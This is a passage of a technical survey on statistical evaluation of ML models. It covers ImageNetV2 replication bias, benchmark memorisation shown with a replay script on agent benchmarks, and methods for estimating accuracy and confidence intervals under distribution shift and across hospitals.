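Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a more specific cause. About ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency was only a rough estimate of its true frequency, the share of all possible workers who would pick it. If the true frequency is 60%, eight or more of ten workers will pick the image about 17% of the time. The original images had already passed a quality filter, but the Flickr candidates included many mediocre ones. A candidate with a measured frequency of 80% was therefore more likely to have a true frequency below 80% than an original image with the same measured frequency.

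They compare this to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. These coins have the same results as the first pile, but on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time.

They also work out the size of the bias in a simplified case. If true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and Beta(α + 1, β) among the original images, and n workers judge each image, the new set is a mixture:

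new set = n/(n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidate distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture still has the candidates' lower quality. The formula does not include the number of images, so a larger new set would have the same bias, and only more workers per image would reduce it.

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, with old and new images in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, which had previously led by two points. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because Engstrom's team paid more and screened its workers, so they also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with only five workers per image. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

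They then estimated the accuracy that models would have on ImageNetV2 if its images had the original set's distribution of true selection frequencies:

adjusted accuracy = ∫ g(s) p₁(s) ds

Here g(s) is a model's accuracy on new images with true selection frequency s, and p₁(s) is the distribution of s among the original images. Nobody can observe s directly, so they tried three approximations:

- Using the frequencies measured with 40 workers as if they were exact reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This repeats the original mistake with less noise, so it still corrects too little.
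- The jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with one worker left out at a time to see how the bias depends on the number of workers, brought the drop to 4.6 points.
- A statistical model of the true frequencies, which allows for the randomness of 40 votes, gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

By the last estimate, the mismatch in selection frequency accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The remaining 3.6 points are still ten times the 0.36-point margin for ResNet-152 on the original set.

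The "plus or minus 1.5" is itself a 95% bootstrap interval, so it leaves out two further sources of bias that Engstrom and colleagues describe but could not correct. First, some workers are stricter than others regardless of the image. Second, workers had to approve the original images twice, once when ImageNet was built and again in the replication, but the new images only once. Either could explain part of the remaining drop.

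The correction also weakens the 2019 conclusion that newer models are more robust than older ones, because the slope of the line relating old and new accuracies falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. If tuning on the old test set had inflated the newer models' scores, they would have lost more accuracy than older models on the new set, and there is still no sign of that.

### Several objects, one label

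Later studies examined ImageNet's labels. Many of its photographs show objects from several of its 1,000 classes, but standard scoring accepts only one label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that models do much worse on these images than on others under standard scoring, and that the difference nearly disappears if the label of any object shown counts as correct.

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue that images with more than one valid label explain much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. They found that about 48% of its images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original images. With standard scoring, 315 models lost between 6 and 14 percentage points. When any valid label counted as correct, the losses ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less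 than one. On a stricter score, some difference between the two datasets remained even among images with the same number of labels.

The contrast between 48% and 16% is doubtful, however, because the two figures come from different relabelling projects. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the whole original validation set from scratch and found several labels on 33.3% of images. An earlier estimate, based on 1,000 images from each set, was 30.0% for the original and 34.4% for ImageNetV2. If the sets are that similar, part of the narrowing comes from a more generous list of accepted answers for the new set.

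Wrong labels do not seem to be more common in ImageNetV2. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports a rate of 11.9%, compared with rates for the original set of 15.7% under a similar relabelling procedure and 11.1% under the one by Volkov and colleagues. But 7.3% of the new images were misclassified by all 66 standard classifiers that Guo tested, compared with 3.8% of the originals. This difference accounts for 3.5 percentage points of each classifier's drop in accuracy. In both sets, about two-thirds of the images that every classifier missed are mislabelled, so ImageNetV2 is harder partly because more of its images have wrong labels that none of the classifiers predicted.

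Guo also scored 36 models of other kinds, many trained on far more varied data. They averaged 79% on the original set and 72% on ImageNetV2, a smaller gap than in 2019. Nobody has yet combined the corrections for selection noise and for multiple labels. The two corrections cannot simply be added, because workers may also be less likely to pick an object in a crowded photograph. None of this later work suggests that overuse of the original set is the main cause of the gap.

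### A script that never looks at the screen

On other benchmarks, a system can score well because it has stored the answers. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which introduced the DigiWorld benchmark and its hierarchical bootstrap, gives an extreme example. Many benchmarks for computer-using agents always start a given task from exactly the same state. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats them without any input from the screen.

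| Benchmark | Model that the script copied | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks, 96 of 201) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks, varied starting states) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can score higher than the model it copies because one successful attempt is enough to copy. If the model solves task i with probability pᵢ and makes k attempts, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. In a fully repeatable environment, replaying that success works every time, so the script's expected score is the model's pass@k. If the model solves a task half the time, a script based on three recorded attempts has an 87.5% chance of solving it.

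Because DigiWorld varies each task's configuration, a recorded tap usually lands on the wrong thing. The script still completed simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place, but it failed almost completely on tasks that depend on the data, such as searching and filtering.

A bootstrap interval would not have exposed the script on OSWorld. On a fixed benchmark of 400 tasks, a score of 71.1% has an interval of about 67% to 76% if the tasks are treated as independent, whether or not the system reads the screen. The calculation treats the tasks as a sample from a wider population, but the script depends on having a recording of each task. It has no recordings of new tasks, and resampling cannot show how it would do on them because every resample contains only the original tasks.

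Partial memorisation can narrow the interval. Suppose a language model can answer 60% of questions of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to 30% of a 500-question benchmark from its training data. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. The standard error is 2.0 points, slightly less than the 2.2 points for a score of 60% without memorisation. The interval runs from 68% to 76%, which excludes the model's real ability of 60%.

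The experiment doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised OSWorld. Its lower score on DigiWorld is weak evidence of that, since the tasks and devices are different. D'Oro and colleagues also say that fixed benchmarks still contain well-designed tasks that test real abilities. The gap between the two systems, which was half a point on OSWorld and almost 39 points on DigiWorld, is more informative. The ImageNet models, by contrast, all lost similar amounts of accuracy and kept their order, which fits a change in difficulty better than memorisation by some of them.

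### What a second set can reveal

Resampling ImageNet's validation set reuses the same images, so the search terms, dates, annotators and rules for accepting an image stay fixed. In effect, one test set is a single group, like one repository in SWE-bench Verified. Collecting a second test set varies all of these conditions together, and the difference between the two scores includes the effect of whatever changed. It also includes any inflation of the first score from overuse or memorisation of the first set, provided that the models have not seen the second.

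This check takes a lot of work. ImageNetV2 took roughly two million individual judgements by workers, and DigiWorld needed 15 purpose-built apps and programs to verify that each task was possible and not already done. Developers who are creating a benchmark can detect overuse with less work by hiding a random part of it for several years. A later drop on the hidden part could come only from sampling error or from use of the public part. It would not show how results change with other photographs or other annotators.

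Rebuilding a test set does not reveal errors that the old and new versions share. ImageNetV2 has one label per image because ImageNet does, so comparing results on the two under standard scoring does not show how many correct answers are scored as wrong on both. DigiWorld varies the starting states but keeps the same apps, and a script with recordings for every state would pass again.

The second set can also add errors of its own, as the noisy matching did, so a drop doesn't establish which score is closer to the accuracy a user wants. Recht and colleagues' three sets came from the same photographs and the same workers. The bootstrap would put an interval of about one point either side of a model's score on each set, and those intervals would usually not overlap. To find out which set best represents the photographs a particular user will have, somebody has to compare the sets with those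 photographs.

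## Estimating accuracy on new data that has no labels

New data usually comes without the labels needed to measure a model's accuracy. Labelling costs money, and some labels, such as whether a patient will recover, don't exist yet. Several methods estimate accuracy on the new population from a labelled validation set and an unlabelled sample of that population. Each method relies on an assumption about how the new population differs from the one the validation set came from, and neither sample can confirm that assumption.

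### Reweighting the validation items

Suppose a validation set has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, and a model answers 95% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. In the target population, half of the items are hard. If the model's accuracy within each group is the same there, its accuracy on the target is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

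which is far below the interval.

To correct for the mix, the analyst gives each validation item an importance weight, which is the frequency of such items in the target divided by their frequency in the validation population:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Each easy item gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each hard item gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average of the marks is again 82.5%. The method assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same.

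The bootstrap works on the reweighted estimate too:

1. Draw 1,000 validation items with replacement.
2. Compute the accuracy on the easy items and on the hard items in this resample.
3. Average the two using the target shares, here one half each.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take percentiles as usual.

The standard error is 1.67 points, compared with 0.95 for the unweighted score, and the interval runs from about 79% to 86%. The interval is wider because half of the estimate now depends on only 200 items.

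If the analyst estimates the target shares from a sample, each resample should also include a new draw from that sample. With 400 unlabelled target items, uncertainty about the share of hard items raises the standard error to 1.78 points. The analyst should also recompute the weights for each resample. In simulations of clinical follow-up data, *Improving Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) found slightly better coverage when each resample had its own weights than when it kept the original ones.

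### When the weights become too large

The effective sample size shows roughly how much information the weighting leaves:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,562.5, or 640. This is somewhat too high because the formula does not include the marks. The hard items have both the largest weights and the most variable marks, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 520 independent target items.

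The loss is much greater if hard items are rare in the validation set. With 990 easy items and 10 hard ones, each hard item has a weight of 50, the effective sample size falls to about 40, and the standard error is 7.3 points. That standard error itself depends on how the model did on the ten hard items, so the interval has the same problems as one computed from a very small validation set.

Real inputs differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows the two frequencies. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell validation items from target items. If g(x) is its estimated probability that an item with features x comes from the target, and the samples have n_S validation items and n_T target items, the weight is

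w(x) = [g(x) / (1 − g(x))] × n_S/n_T

When the populations are very different, this classifier gives nearly every item a probability close to 0 or 1. Most validation items then have weights near zero, and the few that look like target items determine the estimate.

Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of items that the validation set lacks. Suppose 20% of the target consists of a new kind of item, and the other 80% is half easy and half hard, as before. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 66%, if the model fails on all the new items, to 86%, if it answers them all correctly. The weighted estimate is still 82.5%, with an interval of 79% to 86%, because the validation set contains none of the new items.

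### Average thresholded confidence

Other methods use the model's own confidence. The simplest takes the average confidence on the target items as the estimated accuracy, but modern neural networks are often too confident, especially on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort items into two groups:

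1. Score each validation item by the model's confidence. This can be the probability of its chosen answer or the negative entropy of all its probabilities, which is higher when they are concentrated on fewer answers.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of validation items scoring below t equals the share that the model got wrong.
3. Score the unlabelled target items in the same way.
4. Take the share of target items above t as the estimated accuracy.

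If the model answers 900 of 1,000 validation items correctly, the threshold lies just above the 100th lowest score. If 1,800 of 10,000 target items score below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

ATC doesn't need to identify which answers are wrong. Some confident answers are wrong and some hesitant ones are right, and the threshold makes these two groups equally large in the validation set. In the target they may differ in size, and the difference is the method's bias:

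estimate − accuracy = P(wrong and above t) − P(right and below t)

If the model is wrong with high confidence on 8% of the target items and right with low confidence on only 3%, its true accuracy is 77%, five points below the estimate.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many datasets and measured the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy. These are some of their results for ATC with negative entropy, after temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's confidence to fit the validation data:

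| Target data | Error of average confidence | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet, such as ImageNetV2 | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet with artificial blur, noise and so on | 8.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | 12.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Living-17, new subgroups of each class | 26.1 points | 11.4 points |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups of each class | 29.9 points | 18.3 points |

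The result in the first row is impressive, given that models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. The errors in the last two rows are too large for most uses. In those rows, the classes are the same as in training but contain kinds of objects the model has never seen.

Garg and colleagues also worked out when ATC succeeds on a simple artificial problem, where the model uses one feature that determines the answer and another that is only correlated with it. If only the strength of that correlation changes in the target data, the ATC estimate converges to the true accuracy. If the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values in the target data, leaving fewer clear-cut cases, the estimate is too high.

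### Later methods

ATC is no longer the most accurate method on average. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with newer methods on 18 combinations of dataset and shift. Both versions of ATC had an average error of about 8.5 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, which uses optimal transport, and 6.53 for FRAP, the paper's own method. FRAP blends the model's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and measures how well the original model agrees with the blend.

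The ranking depends on the data. FRAP was best on only six of the 18 combinations, and ATC was best on the satellite images. On handwritten digits, simple average confidence was off by 2 points and FRAP by 12. Some of FRAP's improvement over ATC does not depend on CLIP's predictions. When random predictions replaced them, FRAP's average error was 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's.

Another weakness of ATC is that it uses one threshold for all classes. Models trained mostly on a few common classes tend to be overconfident when they predict those classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a separate threshold for each predicted class. On three image tasks, including one with skin lesions photographed at other institutions, this reduced ATC's average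 error from 4.38 to 3.50 points, and from 4.45 to 2.93 with temperature scaling. When the target contained only the two rarest classes, similar changes to several methods reduced their average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large.

In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trace part of the problem to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates the outputs, which can magnify errors in them. When the model seems poorly calibrated, their method uses a function that magnifies these errors less. The resulting score rises with accuracy but is not itself an estimate of accuracy, so a user would need labelled results from other shifted datasets to convert it into one.

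### Bootstrapping the threshold

An interval for ATC has to allow for chance in both datasets, because the threshold comes from one and the final count from the other:

1. Draw a resample of the validation items, keeping each item's score and mark together.
2. Recompute the error rate and the threshold from this resample.
3. Draw a resample of the target scores.
4. Compute the share of them above the new threshold.
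5. Repeat a few thousand times and take percentiles.

Resampling only the 10,000 target items in the example would give a standard error of 0.38 points and an interval from 81.2% to 82.8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the threshold. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 validation items are high-confidence errors and 5% are low-confidence correct answers. The difference between these two shares then has a standard deviation of √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point. If items near the threshold are 1.5 times as common in the target as in the validation set, the resulting standard error in the estimate is 1.5 points. The combined standard error is 1.55 points, and the interval runs from 79% to 85%.

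The true accuracy of 77% is still outside the interval. The resamples contain no target labels, so they cannot show how many of the confident target answers are wrong. More data of both kinds would only narrow the interval around 82%.

### Two accuracies from the same data

A better method could reduce the bias on particular datasets, but no method can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues proved that the labelled validation distribution and the unlabelled target distribution determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine the probability of each label given the input in the target. Determining those probabilities requires an assumption about the shift, and different assumptions can lead to different accuracies.

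A small example shows the conflict. Each item has one feature x and a correct answer y, both either 0 or 1, and the classifier always predicts that y equals x. In the validation population, y is 1 half the time, and x is 1 in 90% of cases with y = 1 and 30% of cases with y = 0. The classifier is therefore right in 90% of cases with y = 1 and 70% of cases with y = 0, which gives an accuracy of 80%. The feature x is 1 in 60% of the validation population and 84% of the unlabelled target data.

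Under covariate shift, the chance of each answer given x stays the same. Of the validation items with x = 1, 75% have y = 1, and of those with x = 0, 87.5% have y = 0. The target accuracy is therefore

0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%

Label shift is the reverse assumption: the mix of correct answers changes, but the inputs seen for each answer do not. If q is the share of target items with y = 1, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) has to equal 0.84, so q is 0.9. The target accuracy is

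0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

Both assumptions fit the data exactly:

| | Validation | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 and y = 1 (right) | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| x = 0 and y = 0 (right) | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| x = 1 and y = 0 (wrong) | 15% | 21% | 3% |
| x = 0 and y = 1 (wrong) | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Total with x = 1 | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |

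With 1,000 labelled validation items and 1,000 unlabelled target items, the bootstrap interval is about 74% to 80% under the first assumption and 86% to 90% under the second. More data would narrow both intervals but would not help choose between them. If neither assumption holds, any accuracy from 0 to 100% is compatible with the same observations.

Knowledge of the subject is sometimes enough to choose between covariate shift and label shift. If y is an infection and x is a fever it causes, an epidemic makes infections more common but may not change the chance that an infected person has a fever, which is label shift. If x causes y, covariate shift is often more plausible. An estimate of the share of positive cases from another source would also help, since that share is 65% under covariate shift and 90% under label shift.

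In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) made an intermediate assumption, that the labels and a few features change together, and proved that the data can then identify the shift. The impossibility remains for unrestricted shifts. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar impossibility for prediction sets, which list several possible answers for each item. Its construction changes the quantities of interest without changing anything observable without target labels.

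### Coverage when the assumption holds and when it fails

Comparisons of ATC and its successors measure how far the estimates are from the true accuracy, but not coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true accuracy. Studies that measure coverage mostly estimate something simpler, such as an average outcome or the share of items in a class. Their results are relevant because accuracy is also an average.

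*Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (Evans, Weinberg and colleagues, 2021) uses a bootstrap much like the one for ATC to estimate how common a class is in unlabelled data. Each repetition resamples the labelled and unlabelled items, retrains the classifier and repeats the correction for label shift. The 95% confidence level therefore applies across repeated pairs of labelled and unlabelled datasets. If the labelled set is held fixed, the intervals from future unlabelled samples may contain the true proportion more or less than 95% of the time.

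In their simulations, the true share was 40% and the bootstrap procedure was always the same. When label shift held, coverage was 93% with normally distributed data and 90% with skewed data. They then changed the distribution of the feature among the negative cases, which violates label shift. The average estimate moved to 35% with normal data and 45% with skewed data, and coverage fell to 7% and 71%, respectively.

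The method can also work well on real data if researchers choose the features carefully. Evans and colleagues applied it to microscope videos of cells to find the brief flashes that occur when a cell delivers new receptors to its surface. They used only features whose distributions within each class looked the same across experiments. In the new experiment, 5.1% of the events were genuine, and two versions of the label-shift correction gave estimates of 4.3% and 5.0%. But they had hand labels for that experiment and used them to check the label-shift assumption.

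In recent studies of covariate shift, coverage also depended on the assumptions made about the shift. In *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026), intervals reached about 95% coverage when the model of the shift was correct but not when it was wrong. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) simulated populations that differ by many small random changes in addition to any change in the measured features. As the random changes grew, intervals from two standard corrections covered the true value less often, even where their estimates were about as accurate as those of a method that allowed for the random changes, because the interval widths left out the uncertainty those changes add.

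*Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that a weighted method's confidence intervals contained the true value at nearly the stated rate when only the inputs changed. When the relation between inputs and outcomes also changed strongly, bias between populations caused more error than sampling did.

### Hospitals that test only some patients

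In medicine, the labelled data are often a biased sample. A hospital knows whether a patient had a raised level of some substance in the blood only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If they use the hospital's records to predict a model's accuracy elsewhere, covariate shift adds to the problem.

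In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) used eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States, to study the two problems together. They trained a model on patients from one hospital with a typical mix of ages and ethnic groups, then estimated its error at three others. One had younger patients and more African American patients, one had more white patients, and one had older patients and more whose ethnicity was unknown or "other". They measured error as the average absolute difference between the model's prediction and the outcome.

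To know the true error, they kept the real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes, with a higher risk for older patients. They also simulated which patients at the first hospital had labels. About 30% did in every run, but the researchers could make labels increasingly rare among the old. They compared four estimators:

- One corrects only for covariate shift. It overestimated the error at all the target hospitals, and by more as labelling became more selective.
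- One corrects only for selective labels. It was nearly unbiased for new patients at the original hospital but biased at the three others.
- The plug-in estimator multiplies two weights, one for covariate shift and one for selective labels, and averages the observed losses. It was also clearly biased.
- Ulichney and Coston's own estimator uses the same two corrections together with a model of the loss. It had the least bias at all three shifted hospitals.

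The last of these belongs to a family known as double machine learning. If L is the model's loss on a patient, μ(x) the predicted loss for patients with characteristics x, and π(x) the chance that the first hospital tested such a patient, the estimate is

(1/n_T) Σ_target μ(x) + (1/n_S) Σ_tested [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] × [1/π(x)] × (L − μ(x))

The first term averages the predicted loss over the target patients. The second term uses the tested patients at the first hospital to correct errors in those predictions. If the hospital tested one in four patients of a certain kind, each tested patient of that kind gets a weight of four. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the predicted loss and the weights, so it is small when both are fairly accurate. The analyst fits the models for the loss and the weights on different patients from those used for the final average.

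Lower bias did not always bring clearly lower total error, which also includes random variation. The estimator that corrects only for covariate shift did about as well as the less biased estimator at one hospital, and the one that corrects only for selective labels did so at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to tell which estimator was best.

Ulichney and Coston put 95% bootstrap intervals around all the estimates to keep the comparison consistent, but they warn that the intervals may be inaccurate for estimators other than their own. They proved that, under certain conditions, their own estimate behaves like an average of independent contributions in large samples, and the bootstrap is reliable for such averages. An estimate that depends directly on fitted weights may not behave this way, so its interval can have the wrong width as well as the wrong centre.

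A second experiment used real test results for four conditions, including heart strain and low blood oxygen. Nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients, so this experiment can show that the estimators disagree but not which is right. For heart strain at two hospitals, the unadjusted error and the estimate corrected only for selective labels were both well below the double machine learning estimate. A hospital relying on either of the lower estimates could overestimate how well the model performs.

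The proposed estimator also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both testing and outcomes, as a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks might, and that the relation between patient characteristics and outcomes is the same in the target. All four estimators became increasingly biased when either assumption was violated, and neither assumption can be tested directly with the available data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly notes that research on performance estimation has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change originates.

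### What a small labelled sample adds

A few target labels can provide information that no amount of unlabelled data can. In the example with x and y, 75% of target items with x = 1 have y = 1 under covariate shift, compared with 96% under label shift. Someone could label 50 such items and conclude label shift if at least 45 have y = 1, and otherwise covariate shift. If one of the two assumptions is true, this rule is wrong less than 1% of the time.

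Labels are also valuable for kinds of items that the validation set doesn't contain. In the earlier example, 20% of the target was a new kind of item, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 86%. Labelling 50 randomly chosen items of the new kind would measure the model's accuracy on them with a standard error of at most 7.1 points. Because these items make up a fifth of the target, they would contribute a standard error of at most 1.4 points to the estimate of overall accuracy. The total standard error would be about 1.9 points, provided that accuracy on the easy and hard items has not changed.

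Labeling a random sample from the whole target requires no such condition. The model's accuracy on that sample is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the target under any kind of shift, and an ordinary confidence interval applies. The disadvantage is that the interval is wide. With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 77%, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference combines such a sample with the unlabelled data. Let s be a label-free guess at each mark, for instance 1 if the model's confidence is above the ATC threshold and 0 if it is below, and let m be the true mark. With N unlabelled and n labelled target items, the estimate is

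Â = (1/N) Σ_unlabelled s + (1/n) Σ_labelled (m − s)

The first term is the ATC estimate, 82% in the example. The second corrects for the bias measured on the labelled items and averages −5 points, so the combined estimate averages 77%. The correction works however bad the guesses are, as long as the labelled items are a random sample from the target and nobody used them to tune the guesses.

Good guesses reduce the variance. In the example, the guess is wrong on 11% of target items (the 8% confident errors and the 3% hesitant right answers). With 200 labels, adding 10,000 unlabelled items lowers the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.35, about what 320 labels alone would give. To get a bootstrap interval, the analyst resamples the labelled and unlabelled target items separately and recomputes both terms. Unlike the interval for ATC alone, this interval is centred on the true accuracy on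 average.

The labelled items have to represent the population for which accuracy is being estimated. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, point out that if the labelled and unlabelled items differ in their inputs, the analyst could be estimating performance on the labelled population, the unlabelled one or the two combined. For example, a bank may learn only whether its approved borrowers repay. To estimate accuracy for all applicants, it needs either to weight the approved borrowers, which requires assumptions, or to obtain outcomes for a random sample of applicants.

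Small labelled samples can also give intervals that are too narrow. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) combined automatic scores with 250 human labels for each of 19 systems. The estimates and their estimated variances were unbiased, but nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. Removing the error that comes from estimating the standard error with so few labels raised coverage to between 94% and 95%. A simpler way of pooling the same labels, which can introduce bias, had coverage of 75% to 91%. The paper recommends checking the intervals' coverage before relying on them, and merging groups that have few labels or collecting more labels for them.

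## Using several hospitals or domains to predict accuracy in the next

A developer often has to predict a model's accuracy at a new site before anyone there can label a sample. Labelled results from several earlier sites can help, because they show how much accuracy varies between sites. Researchers call each site a domain, which means a population with its own distribution. A domain can be one hospital, one website or one year of data.

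### Three intervals from eight hospitals

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 patients at each of eight hospitals. The eight accuracies average 85%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The developer could compute at least three different 95% intervals around that average.

Resampling all 8,000 patients as one pool gives a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/8,000), or 0.40 percentage points, and an interval of ±0.8 points. This calculation keeps the hospitals fixed, so it applies to new patients at the same eight hospitals.

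The average accuracy over all hospitals of this kind is estimated from eight hospital scores rather than 8,000 individual marks. The standard error is 4/√8, or 1.41 points. Because the standard deviation comes from only eight scores, the cut-off is 2.36 instead of 1.96, using the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The interval is the mean of the eight scores ±3.3 points.

The score at a ninth hospital differs from the estimated average because that hospital has its own deviation, with variance 4², and because the average is itself uncertain, with variance 4²/8. The interval is therefore

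±2.36 × 4 × √(1 + 1/8) = ±10.0 points

| Interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 84.2% to 85.8% | How accurate is the model on new patients at these eight hospitals? |
| 81.7% to 88.3% | What is its average accuracy over hospitals like these? |
| 75% to 95% | What will it score on 1,000 patients at the next such hospital? |

Testing more patients at each hospital hardly changes the last two intervals. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.13 points, so the true accuracies have a standard deviation of √(4² − 1.13²), or 3.84 points. With unlimited patients at each hospital, the first interval would shrink to zero, but the others would still be ±3.2 and ±9.6 points. Testing 32 hospitals would narrow the interval for the average to ±1.4 points. The interval for the next hospital would only fall to ±8.3, and it can't go below 1.96 × 4, or ±7.8, however many hospitals are tested.

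A cluster bootstrap that resamples whole hospitals gives an interval of about ±2.6 points for the average accuracy across hospitals. This is a little too narrow because there are only eight hospitals. Readers can easily mistake it for an interval for accuracy at the next hospital, which would have to be almost four times as wide.

### Correcting an estimate by its past errors

The ±10 interval uses no data from the ninth hospital. If unlabelled records from that hospital are available, a method such as average thresholded confidence can estimate accuracy there directly, though with an unknown bias. Labelled data from the earlier hospitals show how large that bias tends to be.

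Three researchers at Meta developed this idea in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*. They call the quantity of interest the primary metric and its imperfect substitute the proxy. If θ_k is the true value in domain k and θ*_k is what the proxy would give there with unlimited data, the bias is

φ_k = θ*_k − θ_k, with φ_k ~ N(ρ, γ²)

The bias has an average of ρ and varies between domains with standard deviation γ. In each past domain, the analyst computes d_k, the proxy estimate minus the labelled estimate. These differences vary partly because of sampling, so the analyst subtracts the average sampling variance:

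ρ̂ = mean of the d_k, and γ̂² = variance of the d_k − average sampling variance of the d_k

A negative γ̂² becomes zero. The plug-in interval for the new domain K treats both estimates as exact:

proxy estimate − ρ̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ_K² + γ̂²)

where σ_K is the proxy's standard error in the new domain. Past domains only have to supply their estimates and variances, so hospitals need not share patient records.

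Suppose a label-free method overestimated accuracy by 3 points on average at the eight hospitals, and its errors had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, where sampling error alone would give 1.5. Then γ̂ is √(2.5² − 1.5²), or 2 points. At the ninth hospital the method's estimate is 82% with a standard error of 1 point, so the unadjusted interval is 80% to 84%. Subtracting the average error and adding γ̂ to the uncertainty gives 79% ± 4.4 points. This is less than half as wide as the ±10 interval because the method uses information about the ninth hospital.

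With few past domains, ρ̂ and γ̂ are uncertain too. The researchers therefore also propose a domain bootstrap:

1. Draw as many past domains as there are, with replacement.
2. Recompute ρ̂ and γ̂² from the drawn domains.
3. Draw one value from a normal distribution centred on the new proxy estimate minus this ρ̂, with variance σ_K² plus this γ̂².
4. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

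Step 3 makes this an interval for a new domain rather than for an average, but it improves only a little on the plug-in version. The resampled values of ρ̂ add variance, but each resample also understates the spread between domains, and the two effects cancel exactly unless some γ̂² values are zero. In the example, the interval would be only slightly wider than ±4.4 points, mostly because the simulated distribution has heavier tails. A rough t-based interval that allows for both uncertainties would be ±5.7 points.

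Here, the researchers aim for 95% coverage on average over the biases that domains tend to have, because no method can guarantee coverage for every possible bias in the new domain. The accuracy at an unusual hospital may fall outside its interval far more than 5% of the time.

### More data per domain, worse coverage

In the simulations, the researchers estimated how common a yes-or-no outcome was in an unlabelled domain, using either four or 24 labelled ones. The mix of inputs always differed between domains, and in some runs the relation between inputs and outcomes did too. The researchers compared three methods: the raw proxy, prediction-powered inference with a correction from the labelled domains, and a version of the latter that also reweighted for covariate shift. The reweighting used the exact weights, which a real analyst would not know.

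Without adjustment, the raw proxy's intervals had low coverage in every setting. Prediction-powered inference had better coverage when each domain's sample was small, but its coverage fell as the samples grew. Weighting alone gave adequate coverage when only the inputs changed. Adding the bias adjustment kept coverage much steadier for all three methods. With four labelled domains, the plug-in version of the adjustment still lost some coverage when the bias was severe, especially for the raw proxy. This loss was smaller with the domain bootstrap or with 24 labelled domains.

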